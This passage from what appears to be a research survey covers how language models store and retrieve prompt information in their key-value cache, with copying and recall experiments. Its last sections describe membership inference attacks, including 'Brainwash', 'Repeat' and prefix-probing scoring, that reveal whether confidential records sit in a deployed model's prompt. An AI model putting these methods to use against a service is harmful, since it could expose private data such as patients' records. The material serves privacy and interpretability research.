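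Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) name the parts of this kind of lookup in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. The information to be retrieved is the payload, the tag stored next to it is the address, and a copy of that tag at the position of the answer is the pointer. The pointer shapes the attention query vector at that position, and the address shapes the key vector. When the query and key match, attention copies the payload to the answer's position.

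Prakash and colleagues separated a pointer to the answer from the answer itself in Llama 3 70B. In one example, the characters in a story fill containers with beer and then coffee, and the right answer to the question is "coffee". A second story uses different drinks in a different order, and its answer, "tea", comes first. They copied the residual vector at the last colon from the second story into the first. Copying it above layer 56 of 80 made the model answer "tea". Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At that depth the vector carried something like "the first drink", and the model applied it to the drinks in the original story.

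### Updates resolved at the question

The tags describe facts that stay the same. If the prompt changes a fact, the model could store the new state right away, or it could keep the old entries and work out the effect of the change later.

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) presents evidence that Gemma 2 9B keeps the original pairs of boxes and items after a swap and exchanges the boxes' tags when it answers. In the main example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt then swaps the items of S and R and asks what is in Box R. The model seems to go from R to the tag of S and retrieve the sock from the place where the prompt first mentioned it, rather than storing "sock" with R at the swap.

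Two further tests transplanted only the attention weights of one group of heads at the last colon. When the weights came from a prompt in which the answer was first in the list, the score of "rabbit", the first item in the original prompt, rose by 6.79. When they came from a prompt with the same boxes and the same swap but different items, the score of the new item rose by only 0.26. So these heads determine which entries are read, and the item itself comes from those entries. Transplanting the vector at the full stop after the swap had some effect on the answer about the box in question, but little on answers about the other boxes. Some information about the swap is therefore present before the question, though apparently not a complete list of the new contents.

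Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, similarly concluded that the model gathers what it needs about a box once the prompt has named that box. Their prompts involved seven boxes and up to twelve operations, such as "Put the watch into Box 1". They tested linear probes on CodeLlama 13B at the last token before the answer, counting only objects that the prompt mentions. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question reached almost 90% accuracy, against 50% by chance, while probes for the location of every object stayed below 30%, against about 12% by chance.

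This seems efficient, since most possible questions never come up. But these experiments mainly show what the model uses, and its cache could hold more.

### A frozen writer and a trained reader

Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, set out to measure what a swap leaves in the cache, whether or not the model uses it. Their prompts consist of description lines such as "Box F has the needle.", then an operation line such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B.", and finally the question "Box F contains:". The operation line names no item, but its keys and values can still depend on the items because the model computes them after processing the descriptions.

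The method splits the model into a writer and a reader:

1. The writer is the unmodified model. It reads the descriptions and the operation line and fills the cache.
2. A mask hides the description lines' entries from the reader. The reader can attend to the operation line and a fixed instruction, but not to any text that names an item.
3. The reader is the same network plus a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights in the attention layers. It processes only the question and the answer.
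4. Training adjusts the adapter so that the right answer becomes more likely. The writer's weights never change, and it fills the cache afresh at every step.

Training therefore can't add anything to the cache, so if the reader learns to name the item, the information was already in the operation line's entries.

For comparison, Wu and Shomali trained another adapter on the same prompts, in the same order and for the same number of steps, but without the mask. They then tested all readers with the descriptions hidden. The table gives the range across two questions and, for trained readers, across three training runs.

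| Writer and reader | Untrained | Trained without the mask | Trained with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0–9% | 75–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 3–25% | 88–97% |
| Mistral 7B | 0–6% | 0–25% | 78–100% |

The untrained readers could still name one of the swapped boxes every time, so the mask had left the operation line readable. The hidden items also had some effect on them. Replacing the operation line's cache entries with those from a prompt with other items moved the 1B model's scores towards that prompt's answer in all 32 sets of test prompts, but changed the answer in only one. The control adapter did little better than the untrained readers, which rules out general practice at the task as the explanation. When the descriptions are visible, training does little to teach the adapter to find the item anywhere else.

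The boxes test is small, but a second test used 300 new prompts that expressed a swap as computer code. On that test, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B got 15% right, the control readers got 11–14%, and the readers trained with the mask got 61–69%.

### The entry as an address

Code also let Wu and Shomali separate the variable that an operation reads from the one it changes. In one example, the prompt sets

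$$a=14,\quad b=18,\quad c=20,\quad d=11$$

and then has the line `a = b + 1`, so the new value of $a$ is 19. A second prompt has the same four values but the line `a = c + 1`, which gives 21. Wu and Shomali took the second operation line's keys and values at every layer and put them in the first prompt's cache. The untrained 8B model then gave the answer corresponding to 21 on 64% of such items, compared with 0.8% without the transplant.

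This result alone means little, because it has the problem that Gao and Gao described. The two prompts are otherwise identical, so the model has to give the second prompt's answer.

Masking the line `c = 20` is more informative, because the answer 21 then disappeared completely. If the untrained model could take 20, or the finished 21, from the operation line, the answer should have survived. The operation line's entries indicate which line the later computation should read, and the number comes from that line. In the terms Wu and Shomali borrow from Prakash and colleagues, the entry works as an address.

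Partial transplants avoid this problem. In a version with six description lines, the address was mostly in the entry for the operand's name, which is `b` in `a = b + 1`, at layers 12 to 15 of 32. Overwriting that entry in those layers with one for a variable that had no value lowered accuracy from 99% to 24%. In about half the cases, the model instead added one to the old value of `a`, which would give 15 in the example above. Overwriting the entry in other layers lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

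The address has several components. When only the variable's name pointed to a different line, the untrained model followed it on 41% of items. It followed position alone on 32% and the stored value alone on 13%. Wu and Shomali write that the model routes by value, which seems too strong for the untrained model. In a direct test, it used the transplanted value to find a visible line with the same number on only 2.5% of items, while trained readers did so often.

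### Reading the value itself

Wu and Shomali tested whether the entry also contains a usable value by masking all four description lines. The reader could then see only `a = b + 1`, with entries transplanted from a prompt in which $b$ was 22, so it could get the answer 23 only from those entries. Three trained readers answered 23 on 47%, 50% and 51% of items, and the untrained model did so on 12%. Without the transplant, the trained readers answered 23 at most 5% of the time.

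Transplanting only the operand's entry worked as well as transplanting the whole line. Layers 12 to 15 again mattered most, with a smaller contribution from layers 8 to 11. So the trained readers take the value from the same place that the untrained model uses as an address. In Mistral 7B, the corresponding layers were 14 to 17, and the gap between the trained readers and the untrained model was smaller. The trained readers gave the transplanted answer on 30–33% of items, compared with 19% for the untrained model.

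The same transplant also made the readers answer 22 when the question was about $b$. The entry therefore seems to hold the operation's input number, to which the reader adds one when the question asks for $a$. The model need not have stored the finished result, 23, when it processed the operation.

Values that the operation line didn't mention were much harder to retrieve. With `a = b + 1`, readers learned to answer questions about $a$ and $b$ but stayed at chance on the other two variables. Wu and Shomali had predicted this pattern, but the statistic they had chosen to test it showed no effect. They explain that this statistic could not have distinguished the cases, and say they chose the reported comparison afterwards. A second reader showed the same pattern, but this evidence deserves less weight than a planned test that succeeded.

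### What the adapter might be doing

One objection is that the adapter computes the value instead of finding it. An outside search can in principle recover earlier text from later vectors, so a powerful enough adapter could probably get the items from almost any later entry. Its success would then reflect the adapter's abilities more than how the model stores information.

Wu and Shomali accept that they can't exclude this. They didn't compare adapters of different sizes or test one of equal capacity on a task with nothing to find. They did train parts of the adapter separately, and changing only the attention query and key matrices gave 71% and 80% on the two questions of the code swap, about as good as the full adapter. This suggests that redirecting attention is enough. But changing attention at every layer can also produce new computation, and an adapter for only the value and output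 matrices reached 70% on one of the questions.

The readers' failures suggest that they learned something narrow. After training on numbers from 10 to 25, their accuracy on the code swap fell to 3%, 4% and 17% in the three runs when the numbers ranged from 30 to 45. Numbers outside the trained range did little harm in the surrounding lines, as long as the answer was inside it. Training on 10 to 99 fixed the failure for 30 to 45 but not for 200 to 299. A reader trained on three box operations answered "nothing" to all 256 questions about a fourth operation.

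These failures show that the readers had not learned a general way to read values from the cache. The cache may still hold larger numbers, because the writer was the same throughout.

The training also lowered the readers' accuracy on new code prompts by 2 to 17 percentage points when all lines were visible. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered a 1B model's accuracy from 97% to between 46% and 88.5% when the worked solution was visible. The untrained model's reliance on visible text may therefore be useful, since the original lines are a better source when they are available.

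The model can sometimes retrieve stored information without further training. Wu and Shomali also gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice exam questions and hid each question from the reader, leaving only the cache entries for the answer choices. The model still answered 60% correctly, compared with 64% when the question was visible. Accuracy was only 30% when the writer had read a question on another subject, so the entries for the choices must have contained information about the question.

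### Changing one field of a prompt

This last result resembles the main finding of *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026), which studied prompts for a customer-service agent. Each prompt has a field such as `account_role: verified_admin` near the top. A rule below it requires the agent to refuse refunds to a suspended user and escalate the request instead. About thirty irrelevant rules, a list of tools and a customer's request follow, and then the model has to choose an action.

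Li changed the role to `suspended_user` and compared four caches. The stale one came from the old prompt, and the oracle came from a complete prefill of the new one. A third kept the stale cache but replaced the keys and values of the field. The fourth recomputed everything after the field as well. If $m$ is the model's score for the new action minus its score for the old one, his measure amounts to

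$$R = \frac{m - m_{\text{stale}}}{m_{\text{oracle}} - m_{\text{stale}}},$$

which is 0 for a cache that acts like the stale one and 1 for a cache that acts like the oracle.

Replacing only the field gave −0.028 in Llama 3.1 8B and about zero in the Qwen3 models. Also recomputing the later tokens gave 1.0, as expected, because this makes the cache identical to the oracle's. The discovery is that when only the field was replaced, the cache held a correct entry for the new role, but that entry had no effect on the decision.

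According to Li, the model computes what the field implies while it processes the prompt and stores that conclusion in the entries of later tokens. He calls these entries notes. The notes with the largest effects were often at punctuation marks, such as the full stop that ends the rule, and at tokens in the final instruction.

The later tokens might just contain copies of the field, so Li ran a test that kept the field the same and changed one word of the rule. The rule applied to `verified_admin` in one prompt and to `suspended_user` in the other. The role was `verified_admin` in both, so the right action differed. Transplanting the entries after the changed word transferred the whole decision, with recoveries between 0.998 and 1.009, while transplanting the changed word's own entries transferred none of it.

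So the later entries contain more than the role. At least part of what the later tokens pass on seems to be the conclusion itself, rather than just a copy of the changed word that the model might compare with the role at the end. In a further experiment, Li estimated a direction in the residual stream that separates the two conclusions, averaging over both roles. Adding the difference along this direction at a single token in Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 0.22 of the decision, compared with 0.01 for a random direction.

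In the false-note test, Li kept the field unchanged and replaced the later entries with those from a prompt with the opposite conclusion. The model followed the replaced entries even though the field contradicted them, with recoveries of 0.98 to 1.02 in three models. This is limited new evidence because the test is close to the first experiment run in reverse. Both build a cache with the field from one prompt and the later entries from another, and in both the model follows the later entries. The more useful result is that replacing only the eight most influential positions changed the decision in most cases.

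### Weaker replications and an exception

Li's abstract reports that the field's own contribution is below 1% across four model families. The replication tested two models, and its result for Mistral 7B doesn't fit that figure. Replacing the field alone recovered 0.137 of the decision in Mistral 7B, which is still a small share, and 0.005 in Gemma 2 9B.

The claim that a few specific tokens carry the conclusion is also weaker in Gemma and Mistral. In the original three models, the eight most influential positions recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision, and eight random later positions recovered at most 0.035. In Gemma and Mistral, the top eight recovered about 0.95, but eight random ones recovered 0.48 and 0.53, so the information must be spread quite widely. Because the replication used a different task, the difference may come from the prompts and not the models.

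The result also depends on the kind of question. When the answer was nearly a word-for-word copy of the field, the field's own entries accounted for between 0.25 and 0.63 of the effect. The answer to a question such as "Which city stood next to Peru?" is this kind of copy, so the entry at Oslo probably matters directly.

Reasoning can also help a model retrieve information from the cache. With only the field replaced, Qwen3 8B always made the old decision when it had to answer at once and always made the new one when it wrote out its reasoning first. In one recorded case, it needed 926 tokens of reasoning, compared with 249 when the whole cache was correct. The new role was therefore already retrievable, and the model could use it without a trained adapter once it had room to go back to the field.

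### When a probe finds something the model doesn't use

Both studies transplant cache entries because probes can't show which information the model uses. In Li's prompts, probes found the field and the conclusion at the same punctuation marks. Li also trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found single features that separated the two conclusions perfectly. Setting the best feature to its value for the other conclusion had almost no effect on the decision, while changing the top ten together recovered 0.50 of the decision.

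Tang and colleagues found an even clearer case in CodeLlama. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes detected that the jar was gone both at "jar" and at the box number. Erasing the directions the probes relied on at "jar" made the model name the jar again, but erasing them at the box number had no effect for removed objects, even though the probe had been more accurate there.

The model thus relies on a mark that records an object's removal but not which box it was removed from. This predicts that the model will make mistakes when told to remove an object from the wrong box, which Tang and colleagues then tested. They put a hat in Box 3 and told the model to remove the hat from Box 0, which had no hat. The instruction should have had no effect, but CodeLlama left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of such prompts, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 49%. Based on the probe's results alone, one would have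 expected the model to get these right, because the correct box was decodable.

### Where the findings agree and where they conflict

Wu and Shomali's results mostly fit the view that models work out updates when they reach the question. Their untrained model uses the operation line as an address and gets the number from the description, much as Oh and Demberg's models find the sock where the prompt first mentions it. The operand's entry also holds the value, but this process rarely needs it. Even Feng and Steinhardt's tags have to be in the cache before the question, because otherwise the model would have nothing to match.

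Wu and Shomali's result conflicts more directly with that of Tang and colleagues, who trained probes at the box number of each operation to list the box's contents at that point and concluded that the contents could not be decoded. Only 13% of the objects the probes predicted to be in a box were there in CodeLlama, and 15% in Llama 3.1 70B. Wu and Shomali's readers, by contrast, identify the item in a swapped box most of the time from the operation line alone.

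Differences in method probably explain much of this. Tang and colleagues' probes for this question read only the last layer. If that means the layer's output, as it usually does, they tested a vector that never enters the cache, because the last layer computes its keys and values from its input. Wu and Shomali found the value in code prompts at much earlier layers, around 12 to 15. Their readers could also use many layers of computation, while Tang and colleagues' probes were linear. A single swap is also easier than a chain of operations. Tang and colleagues' result is good evidence that the final layer has no simple list of a box's contents, but it doesn't show that the cache lacks the information.

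Li claims more broadly that transformers "do not defer their reasoning to decode time". This only partly conflicts with the other studies. Prefill covers the whole prompt, including the question, so the model can form a conclusion after reading the question and still have it in the cache before answering. Li's later tokens include the customer's request and the final instruction. Separating the two accounts would require transplanting only the cache entries between the rule and the request.

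The tasks also differ in how likely an early conclusion is to be needed. Li's rule applies to the account whatever the customer asks for, so it is useful for the model to work out its consequence early. With seven boxes, the model would have to prepare seven answers to be ready for one question. It would make sense for a model to draw early only the conclusions that are likely to matter. No one has yet varied that likelihood within a single set of prompts.

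### What to run on demonstrations

None of these studies tested what the cache holds about demonstrations. Some prompts included worked examples, as in some of Tang and colleagues' runs and in Wu and Shomali's GSM8K test, but the experiments examined other content, mostly facts, updates and rules. Feng and Steinhardt's pairs most resemble demonstrations, but their questions are about a pair in the prompt rather than a new input such as Kenya.

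The frozen-writer method could be adapted to lists of arbitrary pairs, such as "France: Quito; Japan: Oslo; Peru: Tunis". The writer would read the whole list. The mask would then hide the cache entries for "Japan: Oslo" from the reader, which would be trained to name Japan's city from the later entries. The test should include cities that were never answers in training, because Wu and Shomali's readers failed on new answers. It would also need their control without the mask. Ideally, it would include a writer with random weights as well, to show how much the adapter can compute from an untrained model's cache entries.

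The result is likely to be weaker for a plain list than for boxes, because nothing in the list refers back to an earlier entry such as Japan. A swap refers back to its boxes, and `a = b + 1` refers back to $b$, so looking up the earlier value is useful to the model. Bakalova and colleagues found that neighbouring demonstrations pass on what type of word to expect, so a reader might identify the hidden label as a city long before it could identify which city.

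Li's experiment would need labels that change the answer. One could change the three capitals to languages, replace only the label tokens' entries in the old cache, and see whether the model names a language for Kenya. A second version would keep the labels' old entries and replace only the entries after each label. One should also ask the model about one of the pairs, using the same caches, to compare its use of the pairs directly with its retrieval of them.

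The existing evidence here differs from Li's result. By swapping in random words, Bakalova and colleagues showed that the labels' own entries matter directly in their prompts, unlike the entries for Li's account role. Long inputs may behave more like the account role. In a film review, the words that reveal the sentiment could affect the answer mainly through the label after them, so replacing those words' entries in a finished cache might change very little.

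## Can demonstrations be recovered from the model's own outputs?

Training a new reader requires access to the model's weights and cache. People who use a commercial model over the internet have neither, but they can still ask the model what its examples were. This measures retrieval directly, but the results are harder to interpret than they look, because the model can guess the right answer or take it from its weights, and it can answer incorrectly even when its cache holds the right answer.

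### How a model copies from its prompt

The best understood copying mechanism is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe it as the joint work of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a prompt contains "Peru Oslo", with no separator, and "Peru" comes up again at the end:

1. When the model first reads Oslo, a head in a lower layer copies information about the previous token, Peru, into the residual stream at Oslo.
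2. A higher layer computes Oslo's key from that stream, so the key now contains the fact that Peru came just before.
3. At the second Peru, the attention query vector of the induction head matches this key.
4. The head reads the value at Oslo and raises the probability of Oslo as the next token.

The first two steps happen during prefill, so the link between Oslo and Peru is in the cache before anyone asks about it. A single-layer model can't have induction heads because the second head needs the output of the first. The rule works for any two tokens, so a head can copy a false pair as easily as a true one. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where a head can't succeed by attending to plausible words.

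Separators make it harder to recall the right city. In "France: Quito; Japan: Oslo; Peru: Tunis; Japan:", the last token is a colon, and a different city follows each of the three earlier colons. A head that matched only the current token would promote all three cities. To get Oslo, the model has to match both the colon and the country before it.

Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most of the in-context learning in small models without MLPs. For large models, they rated their evidence as medium and correlational. They also proposed that the same heads can match tokens that are similar but not identical. For example, Gao and Gao found heads that match the class of a sentence.

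Matching by class helps with the task but not with recall, because it finds the label of any pleasant sentence rather than that of a particular one. The heads Gao and Gao describe copy labels only if some label appears at least twice in the prompt. Otherwise they attend mostly to the first token and favour no label. In a list where every country has its own city, these heads would probably contribute nothing, and recall would depend on exact matching. About two dozen other heads lower the score of the most recent label, so a label can become less likely just because it appeared recently.

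### Serial recall among random tokens

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, measured how strongly models copy when the words are unrelated in meaning. Their prompts repeat one random "anchor" token 3 to 40 times, with a run of random tokens after each occurrence, and end with the anchor once more. They then recorded the probability the model gave to each token that had directly followed an earlier anchor. Averaging over 5,000 fresh draws removes the effect of the model's preference for some tokens over others, because any token can land in any position.

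In all seven models, the tokens that had followed an anchor were more likely than the random tokens around them. Four of the models were transformers with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The other three, Mamba, Falcon-Mamba and RecurrentGemma, summarise the past in a state of fixed size, so this kind of copying doesn't require a cache with an entry for every token. (RecurrentGemma also has some attention layers with a limited window, which makes the two Mamba models the cleaner evidence.)

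The effect is small in absolute terms. With three earlier anchors, a model that recalled perfectly and treated them equally would give each successor a probability of one third. Gemma 2 9B gave each roughly 0.1, and Llama 3.1 8B only about 0.003. But the models had no instruction to recall anything, and a string of random tokens gives little reason to expect a repetition. The experiment measures how strongly the models tend to copy without being asked, and they may be able to recall far more on request.

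Bajaj and colleagues also switched off the heads with the highest induction scores. In 13 of 16 comparisons, this lowered the successors' probability more than switching off the same number of random heads. In Llama, where the effect was largest, removing 100 such heads lowered that probability by only roughly a quarter, so other parts of the network must contribute. In the three recurrent models, removing the 5% of channels that mattered most cut the probability by 68–98%, compared with 6–43% for random channels. That comparison is partly circular, because Bajaj and colleagues chose the channels by their effect on the same probability.

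A second experiment, closer to a few-shot prompt, places five triples in a long stretch of random tokens. Each triple consists of a unique cue, a shared anchor and a unique target, and the prompt ends with one of the cues followed by the anchor. In the list of countries and cities, the country would be the cue, the colon the anchor and the city the target. The four transformers and RecurrentGemma usually gave the right target the highest probability, while the two Mamba models were less reliable. The targets of the other triples often got a little extra probability too, as expected if the shared anchor alone produces a partial match.

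Position affected retrieval in both experiments, but its effect varied by model. Mistral favoured late tokens and Falcon-Mamba early ones. According to the abstract, retrieval is reliably weakest in the middle of the prompt, though the detailed results for the triples mostly show a rise towards the end.

### When the text repeats itself

Copying by matching should fail when many places in the text match equally well. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, 2026) tested this by asking GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of two symbols, such as zeros and ones, exactly. After writing "011", a model that looks for an earlier "011" may find dozens, some followed by 0 and others by 1. All three models failed on a substantial share of strings that fit easily into their context windows. On longer strings, the share of exact copies often fell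 well below 50%.

To check that repetition was the cause, the researchers built strings of 1,000 symbols from a short repeating block and then flipped symbols at random. The more blocks survived intact, the less often the models copied the string correctly. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the copying task didn't remove the problem. A small model with a different position encoding did much better. The encoding arranges the text in a grid so that the symbol to copy is always in the same column. A one-layer version of the model copied strings up to 1,000 times longer than those in its training data.

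The models therefore seem to fail at finding the right entry in the cache, which has a separate entry for every symbol. Few-shot classification prompts are similarly repetitive, with the same template around every text and only two or three different labels. A model asked to copy such a prompt verbatim could get labels wrong even if it can identify which label each text had.

### Asking for the examples back

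The obvious ways to ask a model for its demonstrations are to tell it to repeat them, to give it the first part of one and ask for the rest, and to show it two examples and ask which was in the prompt.

To repeat all the examples, the model must find the beginning and keep its place to the end. Giving it the first part of an example provides text for an induction head to match. Choosing between two examples should be easiest, because the question already contains the candidate text, but random guessing would still be right half the time. A yes-or-no question is a worse test than a choice, because a model that always answers yes will seem to recognise every example, including those it wasn't shown.

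Luo and colleagues tried the first kind of request by loading a copied cache from a real chatbot conversation, appending the instruction "Repeat the previous content", and letting the model write. The instruction is necessary because attention heads can read the cache only when a new token supplies query vectors.

The output averaged 0.58 on BERTScore, the metric used earlier, and 0.42 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

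| Model | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.765 | 0.687 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.616 | 0.447 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.544 | 0.315 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.540 | 0.324 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.422 | 0.286 |

Their calibrated token-by-token search recovered the text almost perfectly from the same five models, so the cache held most of the text missing from the table.

Luo and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-7B did best because it keeps separate keys and values for every attention head, while the newer models share them between heads and so preserve less of the context. But their own search results show nearly the whole text surviving in the newer models as well, which counts against this explanation. The models also differ in their training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored lowest, is specialized for mathematics, and its low score may mean only that it follows this instruction poorly.

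Recent models rarely make mistakes when the material is short and the request is clear. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to nine models and 50 people in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*. In the digit span task, participants must repeat a sequence of digits in order. People managed 6.88 digits on average, while every model, including Llama 3 8B, correctly repeated all sequences of up to twenty digits. The models were also close to perfect at saying whether a word had already appeared in a list, retelling a short story, and keeping track of who lives in which city as people move. Scores this close to perfect can't show which model remembers more, but they show that models can normally recall a short list from the prompt.

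### Recall from long prompts

The best-known test for long prompts hides one sentence, the "needle", in a large amount of unrelated text and asks the model to find it. It no longer separates good models from bad ones. According to the *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of models for Brazilian Portuguese, most current models score above 98%.

A harder test called MRCR resembles a request for a particular demonstration. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes it as a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times and the model must reproduce one specific reply. Because the requests are identical, the model can't identify the right reply by matching words alone and must also use their order. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of long-context tests, includes a version with eight needles.

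Information in the middle of a long prompt is often the hardest to retrieve, but it may still include the answer. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* therefore rejects some researchers' conclusion that the middle is the best part to cut when a prompt is too long.

Reasoning can also interfere with retrieval. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) gave models a long table that assigns a string of random characters to each number. Some prompts named the number to look up, while others posed a mathematics problem whose solution was the number. The strings are practically impossible to guess, so a correct answer must come from the prompt. In tables of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B found the right string 80.6% of the time when given the number, but only 27.1% of the time when it had to work the number out. With 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, the figures were 25.5% and 2.2%.

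Some of the drop could come from models solving the problem and then losing track of the number. Whitecross and Rahimi therefore took cases with a correct solution, stopped the model as it began to look up the string, and wrote out the number and the exact characters that precede the string in the table, so the model only had to continue. Llama 3.1 8B still produced the right string in only 40.7% of cases with the shorter tables. In one example, Qwen3-8B invented a string and wrote the same one again after getting this help.

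They attribute this to the model's own reasoning, which fills the context with related tokens that compete with the table for attention. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits with copying by local match. Reasoning had the opposite effect in Li's experiment with the changed account role, but there the model had to combine a field with a rule, which isn't necessary for recalling an exact string.

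Whitecross and Rahimi also trained models to enter a recall mode where they can write only passages from earlier in the text. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on the problems with shorter tables from 23.0% to 97.6%. The result shows that a model of this size and design can do the task. It doesn't measure what the original model's cache held, because the training changed the weights that fill the cache, and the recall mode takes its permitted tokens from the text itself.

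### Keeping guesses out of the score

Like "Peru: Lima", a true pair such as "Japan: Tokyo" tests nothing. A better design uses pairs that only the prompt can supply:

1. Take twenty countries and $k = 10$ cities, and draw a city for each country at random.
2. Put the twenty pairs in the prompt and ask for the city of one country, say Japan.
3. Repeat this with new draws, so that every country gets every city equally often.
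4. Run each prompt again without the pair in question, ask the same thing, and count how often the answer happens to be the city from the missing pair.

The draw should allow the same city to be paired with more than one country. If ten countries had ten different cities, a model that remembered nine of the pairs could find the tenth by elimination.

A model that names one of the ten cities without any information will match a random draw one time in ten, whatever its favourite city is. If it recalls a share $r$ of the pairs and guesses on the rest, its score is $s = r + (1-r)c$, where $c$ is the score from guessing alone. The share it recalls is therefore

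$$r = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}.$$

With a score of 55% and $c = 10\%$, the model recalls half the pairs. The formula assumes that the model either recalls the city or guesses. If it could sometimes narrow the answer to two cities, for instance, $r$ would be harder to interpret.

The run without the pair (the never-shown control) should also score near 10%. A higher figure means the answer is leaking in, perhaps because the draw wasn't random or because another part of the prompt mentions the pair. A lower figure means the model sometimes refuses or names a city that isn't on the list.

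Ordinary text has no $k$, so only the control can establish the floor. A model given the words "The acting was superb but the" may continue with something about the plot even if it has never seen the review. The control must therefore measure how often the model produces the right ending for reviews outside the prompt, with the same number of other reviews in the prompt.

### Demonstrations that bring out training data

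That last condition matters because demonstrations can raise the baseline recall rate. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) split items from four public datasets in two, gave GPT-4 the first part of an item, and asked for the second. The second part was never in the prompt, so they counted an exact or nearly exact match as a sign that GPT-4 had memorised the item in training.

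Without demonstrations, GPT-4 completed 11% to 16.5% of the items, depending on the dataset. With 25 or 50 other items in the prompt, each with both parts and its label, it completed 18% to 63.5%. With 100 or 200, it completed 24% to 75%. The paired parts without labels worked nearly as well in most of the datasets, so the text of the demonstrations was mainly what helped.

Suppose a prompt contains 50 items from one of these datasets, and GPT-4, when asked for the second half of one of them, gets it right 60% of the time, compared with 15% when the prompt is empty. The difference may not reflect recall from the prompt, because GPT-4 might also have reached 60% on items missing from the prompt, as long as the other demonstrations were there.

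Some of the increase may not come from memorised data. The highest figure, 75%, is for WNLI, where the second sentence of an item typically repeats part of the first with a name in place of a pronoun. One item pairs "James asked Robert for a favor but he refused" with "Robert refused". After a few such examples, a capable model could construct the second sentence of a new item, especially if the prompt also gives the label. Memorisation and construction are the same problem for a recall test, because either can produce the right words when they were not in the prompt.

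Golchin and colleagues also found that GPT-4's accuracy on the datasets' tasks was strongly and positively correlated with the number of completed items in three of the four datasets. The correlation was negative in the fourth. Each correlation covers only five prompt sizes, and accuracy and the number of completed items could both rise with the number of demonstrations for separate reasons.

### Was this example in the prompt?

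Membership inference requires less than recall because the tester already has an example and only wants to know whether it was among the demonstrations. Privacy researchers study this because a service may build its prompt from confidential records. For example, learning that a patient's record is in a medical assistant's prompt could reveal the patient's diagnosis.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning*, proposed four tests that need only the model's text:

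- **Gap:** Give the example as a query. If the model labels it correctly, assume that it was in the prompt.
- **Inquiry:** Ask the model whether it has seen the sentence before.
- **Repeat:** Give the first three words and compare the model's continuation with the rest of the example.
- **Brainwash:** Show the example with a wrong label again and again, and count how many repetitions it takes until the model adopts that label.

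They ran these tests on GPT2-XL, LLaMA 7B, Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5, with 500 prompts per setting. For each prompt, they tested one example from the prompt and one from the same dataset that wasn't in the prompt. This control addresses Golchin and colleagues' problem, since memorised training data would help with both examples. The score, called the advantage, is twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 1.

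With a single demonstration in the prompt, Repeat and Brainwash worked on all four models. Brainwash reached an advantage of nearly 100% in five of six settings with LLaMA and Vicuna. Gap did badly on GPT-3.5 because that model also labelled unseen examples correctly, so a correct label didn't show that an example was in the prompt. A recall test that asks for the capital of Japan has the same flaw, because the model can answer it without the prompt.

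Repeat tests retrieval, while Brainwash mostly tests use. To pass Brainwash, the model only has to stick with the right label for longer when the same sentence appears earlier in the prompt with that label. It never has to reproduce the demonstration.

Accuracy on both tests fell as the number of demonstrations grew from one to six, and it fell more for the first demonstration than for the last. Wen and colleagues suggest that later demonstrations may overwrite the model's stored information about the first. They can't literally do so, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from changing the first demonstration's cache entries, but each added demonstration divides attention among more entries.

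With six demonstrations, those in the middle were sometimes the hardest to detect. On GPT-3.5, one test had an advantage of 27.6% for the first demonstration and 21.6% for the third. These correspond to accuracies of 63.8% and 60.8%, and with 1,000 judgements per position, the difference could easily be chance. LLaMA showed a similar pattern under Brainwash, with the third demonstration hardest to detect and the last easiest.

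These models are now several generations old, and their task was to sort short texts into categories. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) studies a more realistic service that answers questions about a document. For each request, the service searches a private collection of worked examples and puts the most similar one in the prompt.

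Their simpler attack sends the question with only the first few words of the document. If those words don't contain the answer and the model gives it anyway, the whole document is probably in the prompt as a demonstration. The attacker repeats this with longer and longer beginnings and adds up

$$\ell = \sum_{i} \frac{f(P_i, a)}{i},$$

where $P_i$ is the model's answer after the first $i$ words, $a$ is the right answer, and $f$ measures how similar they are. Dividing by $i$ makes early answers count most. A match after 10 words adds five times as much as a match after 50.

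When the attacker had only a paraphrase of the news articles, this attack reached an AUC of 0.887 against Gemma 1.1 2B. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen example from the prompt scores higher than one from outside it, so guessing would give 0.5. A second attack, which uses another model to estimate probabilities, reached 0.893, compared with 0.743 for Brainwash and 0.619 for Repeat. When the attacker had the exact text, however, the older attacks usually did better than the new ones.

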